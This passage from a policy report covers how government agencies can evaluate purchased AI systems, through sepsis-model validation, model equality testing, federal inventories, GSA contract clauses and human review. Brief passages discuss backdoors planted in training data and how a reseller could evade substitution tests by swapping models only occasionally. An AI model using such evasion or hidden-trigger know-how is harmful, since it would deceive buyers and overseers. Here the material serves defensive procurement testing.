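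Outside testers still often get little access and time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so their paper, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposes three levels of access.

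| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The levels are for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. An agency buying a mail-sorting tool would want a different mix, perhaps only the ability to query the tool but substantial information about its training data and filters. Charnock and colleagues treat access, information and time separately, which would help an agency state exactly what it is asking for.

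Supervision takes up the developer's staff time. To limit the burden and the risk, they suggest measures that other industries use, such as accounts that expire automatically, escorts for visitors, and a single employee who coordinates the evaluation. They think the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, and point out that companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires.

A developer is unlikely to open a secure room for one small contract, and a reseller has no model to show. Several agencies that use the same model could instead send one laboratory with a short list of questions they cannot answer by querying the model. For the tool that summarizes medical files, the laboratory could search the training data for planted text that might make a summary omit evidence. If the laboratory found none, the agency could replace "Cannot measure" in its risk record with the date of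 the search, its extent and the model version. The agency should still not record the risk as zero, because a search can miss planted text and some backdoors leave no trace in the data.

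## How purchased AI systems have performed in use

Researchers planted the faults in most of those experiments. There is less evidence from purchased systems in ordinary use because few buyers publish their test results. In the best-documented case, hospitals bought a prediction tool without seeing its formula and had little besides the vendor's figures to judge it by.

### The Epic sepsis model

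Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it although nobody had published an independent test, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

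Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers published the first such test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They didn't need Epic's formula. The university's hospital already used the model, so they could compare its scores with what the patients' records showed. NHLBI, the federal institute for heart, lung and blood research, gives these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
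| Patients | 27,697 |
| Hospitalizations | 38,455 |
| Hospitalizations with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Hospitalizations in which the model raised an alert | 18%, or about 6,900 |

The model caught the other 843 cases, which made up 12% of the 6,900 patients it flagged. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

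Epic had reported much better results, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so random guessing gets 50%. Epic reported an AUC of 76–83%, while the researchers measured 63%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Epic disputed the findings, saying that the model, used in real time, would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Pew Charitable Trusts stresses that the model identified just 7% of sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Since 183 is about 7% of the 2,552 cases, Epic and its critics appear to be describing the same patients. On these figures, the hospital would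 have investigated about 38 flagged hospitalizations for each such patient. Some hospitals might accept that workload, but staff at others might start ignoring the alerts.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, while the researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers also excluded any score the model produced after a clinician had already stepped in. According to IHPI, the university's health policy institute, Epic had essentially built the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

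The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the model could score well by picking up that suspicion. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* describes a later Michigan study in which the model's accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

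An agency could make the same mistake with a fraud-screening model if one of the inputs is whether an investigator has requested a claimant's bank records. The model would look accurate on closed cases, where investigators had requested records from most of the real fraudsters, but it would be much less useful on the day a claim arrives. The agency should give the model only information that would have existed when staff had to act. It should also ask how the vendor defined a correct prediction and when it stopped counting predictions.

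The model's performance varied between hospitals, so the Michigan result could not show how it would perform elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 47% to 83% in outside tests of the first version, which means some hospitals got results as good as Epic's and at least one did worse than chance. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals also found differences between hospitals, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

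### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company adopted an international definition of sepsis that, according to its spokesperson, did not exist when it developed the first model. Hospitals can also adjust the new version to their own past records. Epic reported AUCs of 83–86% from three sites, according to researchers who tested the new version and cite a video call with two Epic employees as their source.

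*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. This time the results were broadly in line with the vendor's claim, and the updated model performed better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

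| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

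The model can't produce a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the other 70%, or about 42% of all cases. A buyer who is told that a system catches 60% of cases should therefore ask which cases the vendor counted.

Wong and colleagues collected their data after the hospitals had switched the new version on. This could have inflated its measured accuracy, because an alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis. Wong's team found no change in the overall rate of sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely. Agencies face a similar problem whenever staff see a system's output before deciding. If clerks usually accept the mail-sorting model's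 choice of queue, comparing its choices with the final routing will overstate its accuracy. The agency should have some clerks route a random sample without seeing the model's choice.

By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the improved version, but more than 100 organizations still used the original. A vendor can truthfully cite the improved version's results to a customer running the original.

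### Checking which model answers

A hospital can find out which version of the sepsis model it has installed, but a customer of a hosted language model usually can't find out which version it is using. The company serving the model may have compressed it, updated it or replaced it with a cheaper one.

Gao and colleagues describe a way to check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, which gives two sets of answers. The tester then scores how similar the answers are to one another, for example by the share of characters that match, and calculates:

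distance = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, so the distance should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the genuine set, 0.62 within the service's set and 0.55 between them, the distance is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

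Chance alone could produce some distance, so the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles and calculates the distance again. After 1,000 shuffles, the tester counts how many gave a distance of at least 0.12. If only eight did, identical models would differ this much about 0.8% of the time. That is well below the usual 5% limit, so the tester concludes that the service differs from the genuine model.

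Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Anyone can download those models, so the researchers had a genuine copy for comparison. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released version. The true number could be higher, because the test typically detected a change only about 77% of the time in trials on models the researchers had altered themselves.

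A difference in a model's answers can have causes other than fraud, such as compressing the model or adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written. Some of these changes may not affect the buyer's work.

The evidence of deception is stronger for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow" services that sell access to well-known models outside the developers' own channels. It combines Gao's test with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristic features of its answers. On mathematics and science questions, the products one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from the official models' answers. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify a service as genuine, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent.

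A reseller could also make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model only some of the time. If it did so for one query in ten, the distance in the formula would fall to about a hundredth of its size, because the distance shrinks with the square of the share of queries substituted. The tester would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

A federal agency buying through an authorized reseller has less reason to fear a fake model, but it can use the same test to detect unannounced changes. Each month, it can resend the prompts from its pre-deployment tests and compare the new answers with the ones it saved. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms per test, 12 monthly tests would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm if nothing changed. A 0.5% limit would reduce that to about 6%, but the agency would need more answers to detect a small change.

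When the test detects a change, the agency still doesn't know whether the service has become better or worse, so it should rerun its accuracy test and ask the vendor what happened. If the contract requires notice of changes, the agency can also use the test to check whether the vendor complies.

### What the federal inventory records

OMB requires agencies to list their AI uses every year, and the latest full inventory covers 2025. In it, 41 agencies reported 3,611 uses and classed 445 of them as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tabulation of OMB's file, gives the status of pre-deployment testing for those 445:

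| Status of testing | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 45 | 10.1% |
| In progress | 82 | 18.4% |
| Not stated | 318 | 71.5% |

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers to the questions on risk only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and the 445 include pilots and systems still in development. The figures therefore don't show that agencies failed to test 318 systems.

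Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looks only at deployed high-impact uses, which makes the comparison fairer, and finds that more than 85% lacked some of the required information on risk. A use with a completed test but no entry about appeals would count as incomplete, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% were untested.

An outsider can learn little even from a "yes" to the testing question. The question is multiple choice, and OMB does not ask how many cases the agency tried, who ran the test or how many errors the system made. An agency that sent 20 queries could give the same answer as one that checked 30,000 documents.

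The 2025 inventory can't show how many agencies lack access to source code, because OMB no longer asks whether they have it. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) included that question and another on whether documentation existed to show that the training and evaluation data suited the task. In the 2025 form, OMB asks only whether a project includes custom-developed code, and invites agencies to describe "any data" used to train, adjust or evaluate the model. An agency could answer by describing its own test files without mentioning the vendor's training data.

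The best figures on access are from 2024. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* counted the answers for 227 uses that agencies considered likely to affect people's rights or safety. Vendors alone had developed more than half of these systems.

| Question | Agencies reported having none | No answer | Negative share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
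| Access to source code | at least 105 | 60 | 63% |
| Documentation of training and evaluation data | at least 25 | 51 | 14% |

Agencies that answered usually lacked the code for their riskiest systems. They had documentation more often, but it was not necessarily sufficient. For example, the Veterans Health Administration was acquiring a model to predict chronic diseases among veterans and reported that it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" from veterans' medical records.

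Gizmodo made its count before the Justice Department and some others had published their lists. Brookings puts the final 2024 total at 351 such uses, so the shares could have changed after the others published theirs.

The inventory no longer includes the question about code, so neither OMB nor the public can use it to see how often agencies have to rely on M-25-21's alternative test methods.

### How far the entries can be trusted

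Agencies describe their own systems in the inventory and decide which ones count as high-impact. Veterans Affairs (VA) classified 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its 447 that way, even though its work includes public health.

Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although the uses fell into categories that OMB presumes are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the phrase may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to judge whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

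Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had labeled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Another eight uses gained the label in 2025. Most labeled uses kept their label after the change of administration, but an agency that removes the label from a system no longer has to report on its testing.

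Changes in reporting can also look like changes in use. NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses to 425, mostly because the agency began to include research projects. An earlier GAO audit found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. Two agencies had included systems that they later decided were not AI.

Agencies' incentives make some entries more credible than others. An agency has little reason to falsely report that a deployed high-impact system is untested, because doing so admits that it should have stopped using the system. A claim that testing is complete is easy to make and hard for an outsider to check. Without the test report, a reader should treat that claim as unverified, just like a vendor's unexplained accuracy figure.

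Agencies revised some inventory entries around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the minimum practices. FedScoop reports that the Environmental Protection Agency relabeled a records management system as not high-impact, and that its one deployed high-impact use had not yet met every requirement. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot and gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it did not have to stop any use, but its inventory does not sort uses by risk.

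The largest gap was in law enforcement, because the departments without updates included Justice and Homeland Security, which account for 169 (38%) of the 445 high-impact uses. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identities against a database.

AI Analytics rebuilt its tabulation in August 2026 but does not say whether OMB's file includes the April revisions. If the file omits them, VA's 90 completed entries alone could raise the number of high-impact uses with completed tests well above 45.

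### What auditors and interviewers heard from buyers

Interviews with buyers give some of the reasons for the missing evidence, which the inventory doesn't explain. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed for its 2026 review of 13 AI purchases said they had trouble getting access to technical experts and working out how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. VA staff buying a system to help process benefit claims said they struggled to decide how to compare vendors' offers because they lacked expertise.

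Sometimes the way an agency bought a system kept it from requiring tests. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one. That limited the terms it could add, so it could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

In another case, the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot the agency had not asked for. An agency in that position has no written requirements to test the chatbot against.

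Other buyers learned a lot from using a system but did not write it down. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images did not reliably tell different types of dwellings apart. They also expected it to make errors in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record that colleagues using the same contract could consult. FEMA stayed with the vendor for another 12 months. By February 2026, Homeland Security had retired both this system and the disaster-planning tool.

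VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, after deciding that the tool did not improve on existing ones enough to justify its cost. VA did not record any lessons from the project, although it was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention.

GAO did not choose the 13 purchases to represent all federal buying, so they can't show how common these problems are. GAO also found that none of the four departments and agencies whose purchases it reviewed required officials to collect lessons from buying AI. All four agreed to change their policies.

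Some programs in the same review tested products before making large purchases. Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to find potential targets in images, gave small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before buying more. Its managers had learned from early contracts that they couldn't hold vendors to requirements they hadn't written down, and are now adding performance measures before they award the next contracts.

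Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies and analyzed the inventory. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed uses whose developers the inventory identifies. Brookings concludes that agencies need long-term technical staff to oversee vendors. Hickok's interviews with procurement officials, described earlier, are consistent with this, since all of the officials wanted independent evaluations. But these interviews cover what officials want and find difficult, not how often they obtain a vendor's test results.

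Contracts give some indication of what buyers ask for. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026) analyzes more than 1,000 contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate makes up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% concern transparency and 2.4% fairness and accountability.

These percentages are shares of provisions, not of contracts. A 40-provision contract would score only 2.5% for transparency if its one transparency provision gave the state full access to the vendor's test records. A contract of the same length with three vague promises of openness would score higher. To find out whether buyers can get evidence from vendors, researchers would need to count the contracts that entitle the buyer to see test results.

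## Contract terms and safeguards when evidence is missing

After signing a contract, an agency can usually see only what the contract entitles it to see. Most of the useful terms come from two federal texts, OMB memo M-25-22 on buying AI and a contract clause that GSA put into effect on October 19, 2026. Where evidence isn't available on any terms, the agency has to limit the harm an undetected fault could do.

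### What M-25-22 requires

OMB issued M-25-22, its memo on buying AI, on the same day in April 2025 as M-25-21. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, the memo applies to solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 and to older contracts once an agency extends them (*Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, 2025). It exempts national security systems and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

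| Subject | What agencies must do | What OMB only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before award | Test the systems on offer as far as practicable | Demonstrations in conditions close to real use |
| Tests after award | Secure the right to evaluate the system regularly, with the access and time this takes | An evaluation every three or six months |
| The vendor's own tests | Describe the vendor's test procedures in the contract, and stay free to share them and the results internally | Payment that rewards good performance |
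| New versions and features | Nothing specific | Standards that a new version must meet, a return to the old version if it fails, and notice of new AI features |
| Ending use | Nothing specific | Criteria for retiring the system |

Under M-25-22, an agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has chosen itself, and the vendor should not have access to that data. This is hard to reconcile with M-25-21's suggestion of sending evaluation data to the vendor. An agency can largely satisfy both memos by following the protocol for vendor-run tests described earlier and keeping a second set of documents that the vendor never receives. M-25-22 also allows vendors to run tests where that is most appropriate, but the agency must monitor them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

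OMB's M-25-22 requires contracts to make independent evaluation possible, though Hickok reads it as requiring the evaluation itself. Agencies must monitor a system's performance after awarding a contract, but an agency that never uses its right to an independent test arguably breaks no explicit rule.

The memo is weakest on changes to the product. OMB only encourages agencies to ask for performance standards and a way to return to the old version, and tells them to "consider" requiring notice of new features. An agency buying a hosted service should require all three. It should also use another of OMB's examples and require vendors of high-impact systems to supply enough descriptive information for the agency to complete its impact assessment. This is the best chance of getting the data summary that M-25-21 requires, because the vendor must commit to helping with it in order to get the contract.

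### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA runs many of the contracts through which other agencies buy, so its standard terms affect purchases across the government. It published drafts of its AI clause, 552.239-7001, in March 2026 and on June 17, and issued the final text at the end of September. The final version is a class deviation, a standing exception to GSA's regulations that needs no formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

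GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI. In June, GSA narrowed the clause to large language models that process government data. The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It would therefore cover the benefits agency's mail-sorting tool. It doesn't cover face recognition software or fraud scores, so a buyer of either has to write its own terms from M-25-22.

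| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own automated tests | Allowed at any time; contractor must provide the tools | Allowed at any time, unannounced | Allowed; contractor must make "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Record of the system's steps | System must summarize them | System must be able to summarize them | Summary only of steps the system performs and records |
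| Access to a successor model before a switch | Reasonable effort; 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Reasonable efforts | Same periods and effort, but a weaker duty if another company retires the model |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within seven days of identifying them | Same | Same |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing a system | No cap | Cap set in each contract | Up to 25% of the affected order |

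*Automated tests.* The right to test is in all three versions and is the most valuable term for a buyer without access to the internals. It covers the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users, so the agency can test the product with its filters and instructions in place. The final clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use a ban on benchmarking in its standard license to block the agency's tests. However, a developer with no government contract might still suspend the reseller's account. The right covers only *automated* assessments, so red-teaming by hand still needs written permission.

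The March wording required the contractor to provide tools and interfaces for the tests. The final wording requires only best efforts, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that examines the final clause from a private buyer's side. Zava recommends trying out the testing route during the pilot. This is good advice for agencies too, because they can still choose another vendor at that stage if the tools don't work.

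GSA's March proposal asked contractors to provide existing documentation on request, including the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters," its known biases and limits, and anything else needed for the M-25-21 impact assessment. It also asked for system cards or similar documents consistent with the AI RMF, one of the few cases where a proposed contract term refers to the voluntary framework. The March proposal had no exception for trade secrets, but in June GSA specified that contractors need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA moved still closer to contractors' positions on most points after June, so an agency should not plan on obtaining code or weights through this clause.

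The loss may be smaller than it looks, because even the March draft covered only existing commercial documentation, and few agencies could have done much with the weights. It would be more serious if a vendor called its training-data sources or internal test results trade secrets, because agency staff can use those. An agency can avoid this dispute by listing in the solicitation the documents it needs and asking bidders to object to any item before the award.

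For systems that work in several steps, the final clause provides for a summary of the recorded actions, the choice of model and the sources consulted. GSA warns there that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning." The summary would show which letter the mail-sorting tool read and which queue it chose, but not why it chose that queue.

*Successor models.* A contractor replacing a model must use reasonable efforts, which are less than a guarantee, to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. The duty is even weaker when another company controls the old model's retirement, as happens whenever an integrator resells a developer's model. The contractor must then pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

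The notice can still leave an agency enough time to assess new models. Zava notes that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A reseller that took its full five business days would have passed this on by October 7, leaving an agency 54 days. But OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on the same day as the model's retirement, so a customer that kept its tests there would have had to rebuild them while assessing new models. The agency should keep its test documents, labels and scoring software on its own systems.

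*Harmful changes.* Contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs less accurate. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that doesn't test may never have anything to report. Even with a diligent contractor, the delay matters. The benefits agency receives about 19,000 documents a week, so if a change raised the serious-error rate to 1% and the contractor took the full seven days to report it, about 190 serious errors would occur in that time.

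Suspension is the only term in the table that became stronger. In the drafts, the government could suspend use until the contractor had dealt with performance issues, and a contractor might have disputed whether there were any. Under the final clause, the government can suspend use "at any time." An agency should still specify in the order whether it pays during a suspension, because a manager will be reluctant to leave a system idle while paying for it.

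### Industry's objections and GSA's answers

Most of the softening addressed the complaint that GSA had written the clause as though every contractor owned the model it sold. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, pointed out in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use someone else's model. Large developers don't negotiate their standard terms or sign statements of compliance for individual customers. A contractor may learn of a change to the model only if the developer publishes release notes. The association also thought that a duty to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours would overwhelm contracting officers with trivial notices.

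Other objections concerned the test for political neutrality. In June, GSA dropped the words "commercial efforts" and required contractors to ensure that a model followed the Unbiased AI Principles, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The association replied that no language model can guarantee truthful answers, and that terms such as "ideological dogmas" can't be tested objectively. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed some of the June changes but said the duties on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unworkable.

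GSA gave way on much of this. Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to make a model respond factually, and GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must report violations within 72 hours only if they are material. They pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors that handle government data, as Nvidia had urged, and must use best efforts when vetting them. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was trying to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens" and improve commercial workability. Open-weight developers got less than they wanted, since a model is exempt from the terms on foreign control only if its code and data are also published.

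The complaint about resellers is fair, because punishing an integrator for withholding a document it has never had would raise prices or drive the integrator away without getting the agency the document. But replacing firm duties with "efforts" leaves the agency relying on a developer that has no obligation to it. The association's better idea, in the same comments, was for GSA to negotiate government terms directly with the leading developers and give contractors a list of the models covered. One negotiation could then secure notice of changes and access to successor models for every agency that uses a listed model, whichever reseller it buys from.

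### Rights to inspect elsewhere

GSA's clause lets an agency query the deployed system, which is not the same as inspecting it. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* goes further. It requires federal departments that use proprietary software to make sure the government keeps the right to access and test the system, including its proprietary components, when needed for an audit, investigation or court case. The government must also be able to authorize outsiders to review those components. The European Union's model clauses for buying high-risk AI, which public bodies can choose to adopt, require the supplier to cooperate with audits carried out by or for the buyer.

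These rights are easier to use on software installed in a government data center than on a hosted language model. Canadian resellers have no more access to the developer's weights than American ones. The Canadian rule mainly helps by making a department ask about access before it signs, so it learns early if the vendor can't grant it. An American agency can do the same by asking each bidder whether an independent laboratory could examine the model at the developer's site after a serious incident, and who would have to agree.

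### Matching safeguards to gaps

An agency can't use contract terms to obtain evidence that nobody has, such as proof that a model contains no backdoor. For those gaps, the agency needs a substitute safeguard, meaning a limit or check it adopts because it can't test the risk directly.

| What the agency cannot establish | Substitute safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often a rare, serious error occurs | Staged rollout, starting while clerks still sort all the mail | Errors too rare to appear in any stage |
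| Whether certain words trigger a hidden fault | Human review that does not start from the model's answer | Faults that reviewers also miss, or documents they never see |
| How the system handles unfamiliar input | Narrower use, with unusual documents going to staff | Unusual documents that look ordinary |
| Whether the vendor has changed the model | Repeated tests on saved documents | Changes that affect only other kinds of document |
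| Whether the service will remain available | A fallback, such as trained staff or a second product | A fallback that nobody has practiced using |
| The likelihood of a severe harm that nobody could catch or reverse in time | Not buying | The agency loses the system's benefits |

A safeguard has to work against the particular fault it is meant to catch. Random review can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects ten documents a year and staff read one document in 20, the chance that they read at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A targeted check can do much better. A keyword search, for example, is crude but doesn't share the model's faults. The benefits agency could search every document the model has sent to another queue for words such as "appeal" and "reconsider," and have a clerk read the matches.

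Narrowing the model's use is also hard, because the limit has to depend on something staff know before the model reads the document, such as the address on the envelope. Trusting the model only when it picks a harmless queue, such as pay records, would not protect anyone, because the error the agency fears is an appeal misfiled as a pay record.

Not buying should be one of the agency's options, because it can't make some products safe with the means it has. For example, it might reject a tool that stops payments automatically, with no check before the recipient's rent is due, if it could not measure the tool's error rate. But rejecting a system also carries risk, because clerks misfile appeals too. If the agency limits the model to 1,000 serious errors a year without counting its clerks' errors, it may turn down a system that is safer than the one it has. It should measure the clerks' error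 rate on the same documents it uses to test the model.

A safeguard that limits the harm from a planted fault leaves its likelihood unknown, and the risk record should still say so.

### How well human review works

Agencies choose human review more readily than any other safeguard, but the evidence for it is mixed. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A reviewer who sees the AI system's answer first may therefore miss many of the errors the review is meant to catch.

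*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had given some families incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about each family.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A human reviewer can therefore make an accurate system's decisions worse by overruling it when it is right.

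Review seems most likely to help when reviewers have their own source of information and enough time to use it. In the mailroom, a clerk would read the letter and choose a queue before seeing the model's choice. Having clerks do this for all the mail would defeat the purpose of buying the tool, so the agency has to decide which documents to review this way.

An agency can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose it adds 50 deliberately misfiled practice documents to the clerks' work and they catch 40. Their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%. If the model made 1,000 serious errors a year and clerks with that catch rate checked every document, about 200 errors would still get through. Without such a test, the agency doesn't know how many errors human review catches.

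### A mitigation plan for the mail-sorting tool

The benefits agency now has enough information to write its plan. Its test of 300 documents, described earlier, found no serious errors but could not rule out a 1% rate, ten times what the agency will tolerate. Its test with paired letters suggested that claimants' names affect the sorting.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Use | Sort incoming mail into 12 queues, about a million documents a year. The tool may not close a case or set a deadline. |
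| Tolerance | No more than 1,000 serious errors a year (0.1%), set before testing. |
| Unmeasured risks | Planted faults; overlap between the training data and the test; serious-error rates by race and disability. |
| Limits | Mail addressed to the appeals office goes straight to clerks. Software hides claimants' names from the model, and staff rerun the paired letters to check that this works. |
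| Rollout | Clerks sort everything until the tool has handled 4,750 new random documents with at most one serious error. It then takes 10% of the mail for a month and half for two months before taking the rest. |
| Daily checks | Staff resend 200 saved documents each morning. A word search looks for appeals in the other 11 queues. |
| Monthly check | Clerks sort 1,000 random documents without seeing the tool's choices. Examiners settle every disagreement. |
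| Contract | A named model version; 30 days to test any successor; the right to run automated and manual tests; no payment during a suspension. |
| Fallback | Eight clerks with other duties stay trained to sort mail, and practice every quarter. |
| **Stop condition** | **Return all mail to clerks if the monthly check finds four or more serious errors, if 14 or more of the 200 saved documents go to a different queue than before, or if the vendor changes the model before the agency has tested the new one.** |
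| Authority | The mailroom manager can stop the tool without asking anyone. Only the deputy administrator can restart it, after a new sealed test. |
| Expiry | September 30, or a change of model, whichever comes first. |

The stop condition needs numbers because officials under pressure can dispute the meaning of words such as "unacceptable performance." It also has to allow for chance variation. If the tool's true serious-error rate is exactly 0.1%, a monthly sample of 1,000 will contain one such error on average, and four or more in only about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 1%, a threshold of four errors will stop the tool 99% of the time.

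The monthly check is much less likely to catch a moderate decline. If the serious error rate is 0.3%, three times the tolerance, the check has a 35% chance of stopping the tool in any one month and about a 73% chance over three months. A larger sample would raise these chances but take more of the clerks' time. These figures assume that clerks and examiners notice every serious error in the sample.

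The check is also slow. At a rate of 1%, the tool would make about 830 serious errors in a month of full use, so the agency also needs the morning test. If identical documents normally go to the same queue 97% of the time, about six of the 200 will differ by chance. A count of 14 or more would happen by chance about once a year, so the agency would probably waste one day a year on hand sorting in order to catch a large change overnight. At 3.2 cents a query, the test costs $6.40 a day. It can detect a change in the model but not in the mail, so a new form that the tool sorts incorrectly would show up only in the monthly sample, the word search or complaints.

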